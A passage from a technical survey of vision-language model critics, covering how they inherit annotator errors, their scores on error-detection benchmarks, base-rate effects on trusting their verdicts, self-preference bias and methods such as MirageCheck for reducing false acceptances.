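A lucky guess on a verdict copy still earns a reward, as in OmniVerifier-7B. But the critic also practices locating errors, and some of that skill seems to carry over to its verdicts. OmniVerifier-M1, the separately trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, still mostly checks images against prompts. Its score on ViVerBench's chart questions rose only from 0.540 to 0.572, so there is only weak evidence that this training would help a critic of redrawn charts.

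### What the critic inherits from its annotator

Visual-ERM can learn GPT-5-mini's mistakes directly through the loss. If GPT-5-mini misses the extra legend entry, the target report doesn't mention it. A critic that listed the entry would assign that report a low probability, so training would push it to leave the entry out. Visual-ERM can learn invented errors and strange severity ratings in the same way. Random mistakes should matter less, since they partly cancel out over 340,000 examples. But if GPT-5-mini consistently misses a certain kind of error, Visual-ERM will probably learn to miss it too.

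The other critics depend on stronger models in less obvious ways. GPT-4o chose the errors for Critic-V and helped decide which critiques were better. GPT-5 drew some of the ground-truth boxes for OmniVerifier-M1, so a misplaced box would train the critic to look in the wrong place. Seed 1.5-VL filtered the training data for both verifiers, which limits the data to differences that Seed 1.5-VL can usually detect.

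Inherited errors are hard to detect if the annotator also helped make the test. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-5-mini has no role in evaluation, but it was one of three models that drafted VC-RewardBench's annotations. It also appears to have been the judge that matched Visual-ERM's reports to those annotations, because the main F1 of 42.1 is the score listed for GPT-5-mini as judge. The choice of judge makes little difference, as scores range only from 40.8 to 43.0. The drafting could matter more, since human reviewers who merge three drafts may not notice an error that all three left out.

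However, Gemini-2.5-Pro, another of the three models that helped with the drafts, scored only 37.8, so helping doesn't guarantee a good score. Liu and colleagues point out that generators trained with Visual-ERM improve on benchmarks that don't use GPT-5-mini's labels. This is good evidence that the critic is useful, but a generator can improve overall while still making the errors that its critic never reports.

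The inserted errors allow a more direct test, because the developers know what they changed in each program. Before training on GPT-5-mini's labels, they could count how many of the visible changes it reports. The result would probably be too optimistic, since inserted errors were much easier to find in *DetailVerifyBench*. It would still show which kinds of error GPT-5-mini tends to miss, and people could then label more of those.

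## How well critics detect errors

To test a critic, researchers give it outputs whose errors they already know and count how many it finds. Depending on the test, the critic has to return a full list of errors, a true-or-false verdict, a score, or a choice between two answers, so results from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Results also become outdated quickly. The four main tests all used models from before mid-2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

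### Listing every difference between two pictures

VC-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues published with Visual-ERM in 2026, is the most demanding of these tests. The critic receives an original picture and a faulty copy and must list every error. The 1,335 pairs consist of 595 charts, 442 SVG drawings and 298 tables. The team started with about 4,500 pairs and removed ambiguous cases while checking the error lists by hand. Chart pairs contain 2.3 errors on average, and table pairs contain 4.5.

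A language model compares the critic's list of errors with the checked list and decides whether each reported error is real and correctly described, real but wrongly described, or nonexistent. Suppose a critic reports that the March bar in the redrawn bicycle chart is too short, when it is too tall. The soft scoring rule, which accepts partial matches, might give some credit for finding the right bar, but the strict rule shouldn't.

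The table gives strict F1 scores out of 100, counting reported errors as positives. The last column is the correlation between the total severity a critic reports for each pair and the true total severity.

| Critic | Charts | Tables | SVG | Overall | Severity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-ERM | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.5 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
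| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 33.7 | 46.4 | 29.3 | 37.8 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.0 | 35.7 | 19.4 | 29.5 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 25.0 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Visual-ERM before training) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.18 |

Even the best of these scores is low. If Visual-ERM's precision and recall on charts are about equal, it finds about 40 percent of the errors, and about 60 percent of its reports are wrong. The soft rule raises its overall score only to 44.7, so loose wording isn't the main problem.

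Training clearly made a big difference to the 8B model. But Visual-ERM's lead over Gemini-3-Flash is too small to mean much, because Visual-ERM's score can change by more than that when a different model does the matching.

Critics seem to find wrong text more easily than wrong shapes. Every model in the table does better on tables, where most errors are in the text, than on SVG drawings, where nearly half are in the shapes.

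Ranking outputs is easier than listing their errors. GPT-4o has a much lower F1 than Visual-ERM, but its severity totals correlate with the true totals about as well. A critic can apparently tell a badly flawed chart from a slightly flawed one without identifying each flaw. Still, a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in severity. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) reports rank correlations of up to 0.765 between verifier scores and human judgments for edits to TikZ code.

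Reporting a nonexistent error lowers a critic's F1 on VC-RewardBench. But the benchmark contains no perfect copies, so it can't measure how often a critic reports errors in a copy that has none.

### Verdicts on objects, positions, text and charts

ViVerBench, the true-or-false test that Zhang and colleagues used for OmniVerifier-7B, has 3,594 items in 16 tasks. Half the items are true, so guessing scores 0.5. Experts made some of the false items by editing an image or its description. Scripts generated others, such as the mazes, and the rest came from existing datasets. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of nine models, at 0.745, followed by GPT-5 at 0.744. Human experts scored 0.932.

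The overall score hides large differences between tasks.

| What the critic checks | Lowest to highest of nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in a description | 0.540–0.763 | 0.938 |
| Attributes, such as color | 0.608–0.763 | 0.940 |
| Positions | 0.538–0.875 | 0.988 |
| Interactions between objects | 0.731–0.851 | 0.955 |
| Dots that mark objects for counting | 0.527–0.698 | 0.918 |
| Boxes around buttons on a screen | 0.764–0.912 | 0.935 |
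| A chart against its code | 0.540–0.760 | 0.928 |
| A formula against its LaTeX code | 0.758–0.922 | 0.706 |
| A path through a maze | 0.503–0.587 | 0.997 |
| The order of stacked blocks | 0.513–0.671 | 1.000 |

The descriptions in the object task are long, and the error may be in a small detail. One mentions the spire of a second temple faintly visible behind the first, but the picture has no such spire. Models can also fail to notice when something large is gone. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that VLMs often describe an essential part as visible after someone has removed it.

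The position score depends heavily on the model. Many of these items describe a grid of faces through chained directions, such as the face to the top right of the bottom-left cell. The critic must work out which cell the text refers to before it can check the face, so the task tests reasoning as well as vision.

Counting is difficult for critic models. In this task, the critic sees dots that are supposed to mark every object of some kind, such as every red square in a grid, and a single unmarked square makes the answer false. No model scored above 0.7. Checking a claim that five bicycles stand outside a shop is a similar task, because the critic would have to find every bicycle and count each one once.

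All nine models beat the human experts on the LaTeX items. In a typical false item, the code has d − 2 where the formula in the image has d − 1. People probably overlook such differences because comparing long strings of symbols is tedious. The formula fills the whole image, so this result may not apply to small text in a photo, such as the writing on a shop sign. None of the four main tests scores small text separately.

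The chart task also compares a picture with code. In one item, the code places a blue circle at a height of 0.25, but the picture shows it at 0.75. GPT-5 scored highest on this task, at 0.760, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored lowest, at 0.540. A developer who chose a chart critic by overall score would have picked one that did little better than guessing. In the *IChart2Code* tests, a VLM judge was less reliable about a chart's data than about its appearance.

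The gap between models and people is largest on mazes and stacked blocks. To reject a maze solution, the critic has to follow the path and notice where it crosses a wall. Following one arrow through a crowded flowchart might be similarly difficult.

GPT-5's score on mazes falls from 0.507 to 0.317 under the stricter rule, which counts a "false" verdict as correct only if the reason is also right. If half the mazes are false, GPT-5 rejected 38 percent of the false ones for a wrong reason. On charts, its score falls only from 0.760 to 0.744, so when it correctly rejected a chart, it had usually found the actual mismatch.

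ViVerBench contains both correct and incorrect items, so it could measure false alarms, but the published scores combine false alarms with missed errors. A score of 0.745 could come from a critic that passes 95 percent of correct items and catches 54 percent of incorrect ones, or from one that passes 54 percent of correct items and catches 95 percent of incorrect ones.

### Checking an answer step by step

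A useful critic should find the step that went wrong in a multi-step reasoning answer. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,645 answers from seven VLMs, containing 5,604 steps in total. The models made the errors themselves. Three annotators labeled each step and explained each error.

Wu and colleagues then had 24 VLMs judge the final answer and each step, and explain any error they found. They computed an F1 for each of these jobs, counting errors as positives, and combined the three:

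score = (F1 for answers × F1 for steps × F1 for explanations)^(1/3)

This formula lowers the score of a critic that guesses. F1 scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.40 but a combined score of 0.31.

GPT-4o scored highest, at 52.4 out of 100, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 51.3. The best open model, LLaVA-Critic-72B, was trained to write critiques and scored 42.6. Human experts scored 86.5 on a sample of 265 answers. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing at judging answers and steps. These models are all old now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the types of mistake are still worth knowing.

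The critics were worse at checking what an answer said about the image than at checking its logic. GPT-4o scored 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, while people did slightly better on perception. Misreading the image also led to mistakes in the reasoning tasks. In a sample Wu and colleagues reviewed, 38 percent of the critics' mistakes in these tasks came from perception alone and another 22 percent from perception and reasoning together. In one example, the critic accepted a step based on misread values from the picture.

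The critics also marked too few answers as wrong. About 30 percent of the final answers were wrong, but GPT-4o marked only 24 percent as wrong, and LLaVA-1.6-34B only 6 percent.

Later models show signs of the same weakness. *INSPECT* (September 2026), a robotics paper, tested verifiers on claims about frames of assembly videos. Its trained verifier caught 11 of 20 claims that the image contradicted, and Qwen3-VL caught none with either of two methods. With only 20 such claims, the trained verifier's true rate could easily be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent. *MMPCBench* (August 2026) measures how often models notice flaws in the inputs they receive, not in another model's output. The error-detection scores were 40.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 37.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28.2 percent for GPT-5.2.

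Wu and colleagues' LookBack method turns each step into questions about the image, has the model answer them, and only then asks for a verdict. This raised GPT-4o's score from 52.2 to 57.7 and InternVL2-26B's from 25.2 to 38.7, with most of InternVL2-26B's gain coming from perception tasks. With LookBack, GPT-4o marked 33 percent of the answers as incorrect, more than were actually wrong, so some of its rejections must have been false alarms.

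An error in one step also caused false alarms about other steps. Wu and colleagues put an error into the middle of otherwise correct reasoning and checked how the models judged the other steps. The models rejected many more of the correct steps than they had without the error, especially those after it. A critic that does this might detect that the bicycle chart's March value is wrong and then reject a correct statement about the legend.

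### Scoring one answer or comparing two

How many errors a critic appears to miss depends heavily on how it gives its judgment. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) compared several ways of giving judgments, using more than 4,000 altered outputs and 40 kinds of alteration. The part that covers text about images has 1,726 altered answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers and altered them. Human reviewers judged that 1,253 of the changes were real errors and that the other 473 were harmless and shouldn't affect the score.

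The errors are often small, such as changing the strawberries on a table to raspberries, replacing a cupcake's rainbow sprinkles with chocolate ones, or adding a red shopping bag to a pedestrian crossing a rainy street.

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B in three ways:

- With single scoring, the model scores each answer by itself. It misses an error if the faulty answer gets the same score as the original.
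- With pairwise comparison, the model sees both answers and says which is better. It misses an error if it doesn't choose the original. Each test runs twice, with the answers in opposite orders.
- With a reference, the model scores the faulty answer while looking at the original. It misses an error if it gives a perfect score.

In some versions, the model also judged qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. The table gives the range across the four models.

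| Method | Errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 32–44% | 50–57% |
| Single scoring, separate qualities | 25–33% | 58–74% |
| Pairwise comparison | 13–23% | 82–87% |
| Pairwise comparison, separate qualities | 12–16% | 78–88% |
| Score with a reference | 15–22% | 74–83% |

Pairwise comparison misses the fewest errors, and Khan and colleagues conclude that it is the most reliable method. That conclusion is hard to accept because the last column shows that the models usually preferred one answer even when the two differed only by a harmless change and should have been called equally good. In the plain pairwise test, the models chose the original over an answer with a real error 77 to 87 percent of the time, so a real error affected the verdict about as often as a harmless change did.

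The other methods have the same problem. With a plain single score, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 68 percent of the real errors and 57 percent of the harmless changes. That 11-point difference is the largest for any model and method in the image-to-text results. Much of the measured detection may therefore be a reaction to any change in the text, or random variation in the scores. By the published definition, a faulty answer that gets a higher score than the original also counts as detected.

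The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, since the harmless changes began as attempts to insert an error. Some may have made the answer slightly worse, even if the reviewers thought they deserved no penalty. But only a large number of such cases would explain rates above 80 percent.

Pairwise comparison also gives the critic help it usually wouldn't have, because one of the two answers is good and the differences between them show where to look. A critic checking a single description of the bicycle chart has no correct description to compare it with. Even if it compares two descriptions from the same generator, both may wrongly put the March bar at 60.

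A reference answer helps less when its wording differs from that of the answer being checked. Khan and colleagues first used a reference that matched the faulty answer word for word except at the error, and Gemini's miss rate was 15.1 percent. When they replaced that reference with a reworded one that had the same meaning, the miss rate rose to 18.8 percent.

With single scoring, the models most often missed errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation. Visual grounding errors include wrong objects, attributes and positions, invented details and omissions. Semantic interpretation errors include cultural mistakes, such as calling a kimono a sari, and self-contradictory statements. Pairwise comparison greatly reduced misses of both kinds.

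More reasoning reduced missed errors when the models scored single answers on separate qualities, but generally increased them in pairwise comparison. Sometimes a model described an error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. This happened more often with single scoring, though counting those explanations as detections improved the results only slightly. Having the critic list errors would avoid this problem, because a program could compute the score from the list.

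### What an acceptance is worth

How far a user can trust an accepted output depends on how often the generator is right as well as on the critic's detection rate. A critic that passes 95 percent of correct outputs and 40 percent of wrong ones would score 0.775 on a test with equal numbers of each, slightly higher than any of the nine models scored on ViVerBench.

Let c be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. If acceptance is the positive call, the critic's precision is

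precision = 0.95c / (0.95c + 0.40(1 − c))

A good generator gets 750 of 1,000 outputs right and 250 wrong. The critic accepts about 712 of the correct outputs and 100 of the wrong ones, so 88 percent of what it accepts is correct. A weak generator gets only 200 of 1,000 outputs right and 800 wrong. The same critic accepts 190 of the correct outputs and 320 of the wrong ones, so only 37 percent of what it accepts is correct.

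| Generator's outputs that are correct | Accepted outputs that are correct | Rejected outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 39% |
| 75% | 88% | 80% |
| 20% | 37% | 98% |

The last column shows the opposite problem. When the generator is right 95 percent of the time, most of the critic's rejections are false alarms because few outputs are wrong. As a generator improves, its user should trust the critic's acceptances more and its rejections less.

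The same thing happens within a single generator's work. The generator may be right about nearly all simple bar charts and wrong about most crowded scatter plots, so the critic's acceptance would mean much less for a scatter plot. If only 20 percent of all outputs are correct, the critic could pass no more than about 1 in 80 wrong outputs for 95 percent of accepted outputs to be correct. None of the results from the four main tests comes close to that rate.

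The calculation assumes that the critic's two rates are the same for every generator and image, which is unlikely. A weak generator may make mistakes that are easy to catch. But an image that is hard for the generator is probably hard for the critic too, and then the critic would pass more than 40 percent of the wrong outputs on the images where wrong outputs are most common.

Test scores need the same caution because the share of wrong outputs differs from test to test. Half the items in ViVerBench are wrong, as are about 30 percent of the final answers in VISCO and every copy in VC-RewardBench. A critic's precision on any of these tests would change if the share of wrong outputs changed. It is more useful to publish the share of correct outputs the critic passes and the share of wrong outputs it passes, because users can combine these figures with the accuracy of their own generator.

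### Artificial errors and automatic judges

Khan and colleagues inserted all their errors on purpose, and ViVerBench contains many inserted errors too. Real errors can be much harder to find, as they were in *DetailVerifyBench*.

Artificial tests also have a different mix of errors from ordinary output. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), people marked the hallucinated passages in VLMs' answers to a series of questions, and 62 percent were invented objects. In the image-to-text test by Khan and colleagues, only 7 percent of the errors are invented details, or 15 percent including cases where one object replaces another. A critic's average miss rate on this test could therefore be quite different from its rate on ordinary output, even if its miss rate for each type of error were the same in both.

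*VISCO* avoids both problems by using the models' own mistakes, but those models date from 2024. Current generators probably make fewer errors, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. A test of natural errors needs new examples and human labels every time generators improve, which makes it expensive to keep up to date.

Automatic graders add some noise. *Contextualized Evaluation* ran several graders three times on the same 20 samples. One of them, MMHal, gave an average score of 33.1 percent with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a difference of a point or two between critics may come from the grader alone.

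Missing entries in the answer key are a more serious problem for tests like VC-RewardBench. The judge matches the errors a critic reports against the checked list, so it counts a real error that the annotators missed as a false alarm. This matters more as critics improve, because better critics will find more of these errors and lose points for them. Checking a sample of the supposed false alarms against the images could show roughly how large the problem is.

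Unusual agreement between models can also point to mistakes in an answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in MMStar, a general test of image understanding, where every model with a readable answer chose the same option and the answer key marked it wrong. The models may all have made the same mistake on some of these questions, so a person still has to check each one.

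The same audit compared three models' answers with and without the images. On 20.2 percent of MMStar's questions, seeing the image brought no overall gain in accuracy, even though the questions were chosen to require it. A critic could likewise pass some tests without using the image, by rejecting descriptions that sound odd. Rerunning a critic's test without the images would show how much of its score comes from comparing the output with the image.

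## Why critics pass wrong outputs and flag correct ones

The case for using a critic assumes that checking an output is easier than producing it. Chen and colleagues apply this premise to rendered images in *Learning Only with Images*. To redraw the bicycle chart, a generator has to recognize the chart type, read every value and label, and write working code that reproduces them. The critic only has to find where two pictures differ. It can notice that the March bar is taller in one picture than in the other without knowing that the bar stands for 40 bicycles.

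The argument is plausible, but Chen and colleagues present it as an observation and don't measure how much easier the check is. Their results offer some indirect support. Their critic, a VLM with 72 billion parameters, scored 47.3 when it wrote chart code itself, while a generator a tenth its size, trained on its feedback, scored 64.4. The feedback apparently helped the generator outperform the critic, although the training also rewarded the generator just for writing code that ran.

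When the output is a description, the critic has only one picture. To check a claim that the March bar reaches 60, it has to find the bar and read its height against the axis, just as the generator did. If it reads 40, it can reject the claim without further work, but if it misreads the bar as 60, it will accept the claim. This is why Jin and colleagues object that a proposed answer about an image may be no easier to check than to produce.

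Having a second picture doesn't guarantee a reliable check either. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one visual property at a time in the code of web pages, such as font weight or corner roundness, and asked 13 VLMs to list the differences between the old and new screenshots. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7 percent of the 3,900 changes. Comparing screenshots may still be easier than writing the page's code, but a critic this weak would miss most small faults.

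### Models checking their own answers

Jin and colleagues tested their objection on medical images. Six small open VLMs answered questions from five datasets on topics such as findings, anatomy and counts, and then each model judged its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, was about 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. These figures imply that the models accepted a little over 80 percent of their right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

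Medical images may be unusually hard for critics. In a smaller comparison of five VLMs, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

The models might simply have been lenient with everyone. To find out, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written each answer. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

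log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer

The first term measures how lenient a verifier is in general, and the second measures how convincing a generator's errors are to all verifiers. The last term applies only when a model judges its own answer. It was positive for all six models, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. Suppose a verifier accepts a certain wrong answer 60 percent of the time when another model wrote it. If the verifier had written the same answer itself, it would accept it 78 percent of the time with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93 percent of the time with 8.53.

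The result supporting a separate critic came from an experiment with only wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether such a critic would also reject more correct ones. A second experiment used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. Having a similar model from the group check each answer, instead of the model that wrote it, would therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. If these averages held, balanced accuracy would rise by only about 3.5 points. The results also varied widely between models. The gap between how often Gemma accepted its own answers and other models' answers was 26 points larger for wrong answers than for right ones, whereas Phi-4's gap was 7 points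 smaller.

None of the six models was trained as a critic, and none was much larger than the rest. The experiment therefore does not show how much a critic trained for the task, or a far stronger one, would help.

### Critics from another family

*When to Rethink* (2026) provides some evidence that a critic from a different model family can help. It used InternVL3 models to decide whether to accept answers from Qwen2.5-VL models or have them try again. This improved the final answers on three benchmarks, and larger critics generally helped more. But the baseline had no checking, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from using a different family.

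Models from the same family may be poor checks on each other. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs write captions for 4,500 photographs and score their own and each other's. Every model favored its own captions, even after the scores were adjusted for each judge's tendency to score high or low and for how highly the judges as a group rated each caption writer. LLaVA-1.5 also favored captions from other LLaVA models, perhaps because the models share components and training data.

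However, a critic from a different model family isn't necessarily independent of the model it checks. InternVL2.5-8B favored captions from LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision, which come from other developers. Koyama and colleagues measured scoring preferences, so their results don't show how many errors these models would miss in each other's captions. Combining the scores of several models reduced the bias.

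It is also unclear how different a critic becomes from its base model after further training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models, treats a base model and its post-trained version as different families because they often behave very differently. By that reasoning, Visual-ERM may be partly independent of the Qwen model it was trained from.

Models from different families sometimes make the same error. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain scan with a lesion on the patient's left, which by convention appears on the right side of the scan. When asked which hemisphere was abnormal, three of four leading VLMs answered "Right", apparently because they went by the sides of the picture. A critic from any company would approve this wrong answer if it made the same assumption. The paper notes that errors of this kind are rare.

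### Why looking again often fails

The models may have accepted wrong answers because they weren't really using the image. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with a very similar one, usually from the same dataset and type of question, and repeating the check. After the swap, 66.4 percent of the false acceptances remained, as did 70.4 percent of the correct ones. The image therefore affected some verdicts, but swapping it reversed false acceptances only slightly more often than correct ones. The test is imperfect because two similar scans may show the same finding.

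Pointing the model to the relevant part of the image didn't clearly help it tell right answers from wrong ones either. In 194 cases where annotators had marked that region, showing the mark lowered the model's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points, but also lowered its acceptance of right answers by 6.4 points.

Another explanation is that models tend to agree with an answer they are shown. Jin and colleagues therefore hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0 percent of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. They scored 1,503 of these second attempts, and only 8.3 percent were correct. Hiding the answer can't help much if the model misreads the image in the same way each time.

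Even so, models agree too readily with the answers they are shown. The team took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had two different answers to the same question and offered it each one in turn. Phi-4 accepted both in 187 cases. The two answers were "yes" and "no" in 68 of the 255 cases, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a specific observation that could prove an answer wrong. They tried supplying one to five models that had to judge claims about whether the center of an annotated region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models reached a correct verdict in 48.3 percent of attempts without help, 44.3 percent when given a true but irrelevant coordinate (such as the height of the center for a left-or-right question), and 57.3 percent when given the relevant coordinate.

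Giving the models the relevant fact helped, but they still scored only 57.3 percent, even though the coordinate nearly determines the answer. Some replies contained no readable verdict, but even among the rest, only 60.4 percent were correct, so the models often failed to use good evidence when they had it.

### Turning the answer into a test

MirageCheck, which Jin and colleagues built from these findings, rechecks only the answers that a model has already accepted. The same model carries out all three steps (Contrast, Measure and Bind), but it starts each one afresh and sees only part of the information. The team tested the method on medical questions, but the bicycle chart is an easier example. Suppose the model has accepted 60 as the height of the March bar.

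| Step | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast: answer again | The chart and the original question | 40 |
| Contrast: write a test | Both answers, but no chart | "Which gridline is level with the top of the March bar?" |
| Measure | The chart and the new question, but neither answer | "The line marked 40" |
| Bind | The observation and both answers in random order | 40 |

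Bind has picked 40, so MirageCheck no longer accepts 60. This can work even if the second answer is wrong. If the second answer had been 50, an observation that the bar stops at 40 would still count against 60. But the observation can also be wrong, and a model that has misread the bar once may easily misread it again.

A preliminary version of the check withdrew 23.9 percent of false acceptances and 12.1 percent of correct ones, so it was about twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At these rates, the check is useful only if more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Otherwise, it overturns more right answers than wrong ones.

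Averaged across the six models, the full method lowered false acceptance from 71.0 to 44.8 percent and raised balanced accuracy from 55 to 60 percent. (Averaged by dataset, false acceptance was lower still, at 39.5 percent.) The best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the answer, had 59.4 percent false acceptance and 57 percent balanced accuracy.

As false acceptance fell, the model also rejected many more right answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, false acceptance fell from 72.5 to 40.3 percent, but the share of right answers that the model rejected rose from 14.8 to 31.4 percent. The method still did better than withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random, which lowered balanced accuracy. A simpler rule, which withdraws an acceptance whenever the second answer disagrees with the first, lowered false acceptance only to 64.9 percent,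 so the extra steps reduce it more than a second answer alone does.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but it is more effective than a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. On a sample from two datasets, MirageCheck accepted 55.8 percent of the wrong answers, while the vote accepted 76.0 percent. MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was lowest on MedXpert-QA, at 51.8 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

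The three steps could use different models. If a separate critic took the measurement, the generator's misreading might not recur. Jin and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

### Seeing what should be there

A critic can also accept a claim because it is usually true. *MissingBench-Verified* tests this with 452 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair is an edited copy of the other, with a part removed that the object needs to work, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. The model sees one photograph at a time and decides whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

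Nine models released in 2026 recognized that the part was missing in 39.6 to 70.1 percent of the edited photographs. They were right about 94.2 to 99.8 percent of the originals, so they could generally recognize parts that were present. Three people were right about 97.6 percent of the edited photographs, but their answers also determined which photographs needed further editing, which inflates their score somewhat. When the models were wrong about an edited photograph, all nine chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see", so their mistakes weren't mainly cases of doubt.

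Using several of these models together wouldn't solve the problem, because all nine missed the same 73 parts. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such part in the whole set.

Naming the part in the question might have suggested that it was there, so the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models still listed the removed part for 20 to 49 percent of the edited photographs. A critic with the same bias could easily pass a description that includes a handlebar the bicycle doesn't have.

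Outside evidence corrected only some of the errors. The researchers gave the models a simulated report that an object detector hadn't found the part. When the report came before the question, the models recognized an average of 57.7 percent of missing parts, up from 50.6 percent. When it came after the model's first answer, along with a request to reconsider, the average rose to 66.1 percent. Even then, the models kept between 44 and 85 percent of their initial errors. In UNIHD, GPT-4V also kept its original judgment despite correct evidence from a tool.

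Expectations don't explain every kind of error. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) used 10,791 questions about whether an object had a certain attribute, all with the correct answer "no". It measured how strongly a model leaned toward "yes" without a real image and compared this with the model's mistakes. The leaning didn't explain the mistakes overall, although it predicted mistakes about color but not about material.

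### Details that get lost

A VLM works from the features that its image encoder extracts, so it can't recover a detail that the encoder leaves out. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 VLMs on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images with a known difference, and its results fit this explanation. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 52.5 to 70.6 percent right when the change affected something like an object or an action, but only 8.7 to 33.3 percent when it affected noise, texture, overall color or lighting. On these subtler changes, they answered that there was no difference 51.3 to 80.9 percent of the time.

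A model's size helps, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about noise correctly, while Grok 4.3, also a large commercial model, answered 5.3 percent correctly. Wan and colleagues suggest that training and the encoder both matter, but they don't test the encoders separately.

For a chart critic, the most relevant questions are probably those about things that appear or disappear, such as an extra legend entry. The best score on these was 79.6 percent. Even that may overstate the ability to detect such changes, because a rule that uses only the capitalization and punctuation of the answer options, without the images, scores 61.2 percent.

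Lost detail seems to explain only part of what critics miss. When Zhang and colleagues altered web pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5 percent of the largest alterations but only 22.7 percent of the smallest ones of the same types, as lost detail would predict. But across the 13 types of change, neither the number of changed pixels nor the distance between CLIP embeddings predicted which types the models would find. Gemini found 87.0 percent of the changes that moved whole rows of text, whereas the typical model found only 4.0 percent of the changes in line spacing.

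The encoder can also capture a detail that then doesn't affect the answer. *MissingBench-Verified* trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell edited photographs from originals. From the second layer on, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's immediate answers had an AUROC of 0.82. When the model reasoned first, it recognized only 29.4 percent of the missing parts.

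This could mean that the model's features encode the absence but its answer leaves it out. But the classifier may have detected traces of the editing. In a related test, a classifier applied to an area far from the missing part did as well as one applied to the part's location. It is therefore unclear whether a better encoder would fix these errors or whether the problem lies in how the model turns its features into an answer.

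### What causes false alarms

Many false alarms come from real differences that don't matter. In tests by Khan and colleagues, for example, harmless changes affected many of the critics' judgments. They think asking a critic to rate several qualities separately makes it overly sensitive to minor differences. A critic given a reference answer may also penalize a valid alternative for differing from it.

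Other false alarms have no basis in the pictures. Zhang and colleagues included 500 pairs of identical screenshots in their test of web pages, so any difference a model reported within those pairs did not exist.

| Model | Real changes found | Identical pairs with an invented difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
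| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 5.1% | 0.0% |

GLM-4.6V-Flash invented a difference in identical pairs more often than it found a real change in altered ones. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct avoided false alarms by reporting almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 found a fair number of changes and rarely invented any. Identical screenshots are the easiest case, though. A good copy of a chart usually differs from the original in small ways, so the critic has more chances to report a fault.

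The prompt can make false alarms more likely. Chen and colleagues instruct their critic to describe the specific discrepancies between two pictures, which implies that there are some. They don't report how often it invents discrepancies when the copy is good. *MissingBench-Verified* gives some idea of how much the wording matters, although its prompt encourages suspicion without presupposing a fault. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B that it was "a careful visual inspector" and asked it to work step by step, it recognized 45.6 percent of the missing parts, up from 29.4 percent, but it also reported 7.5 percent of the parts in the original photographs as missing, up from 2.9 percent.

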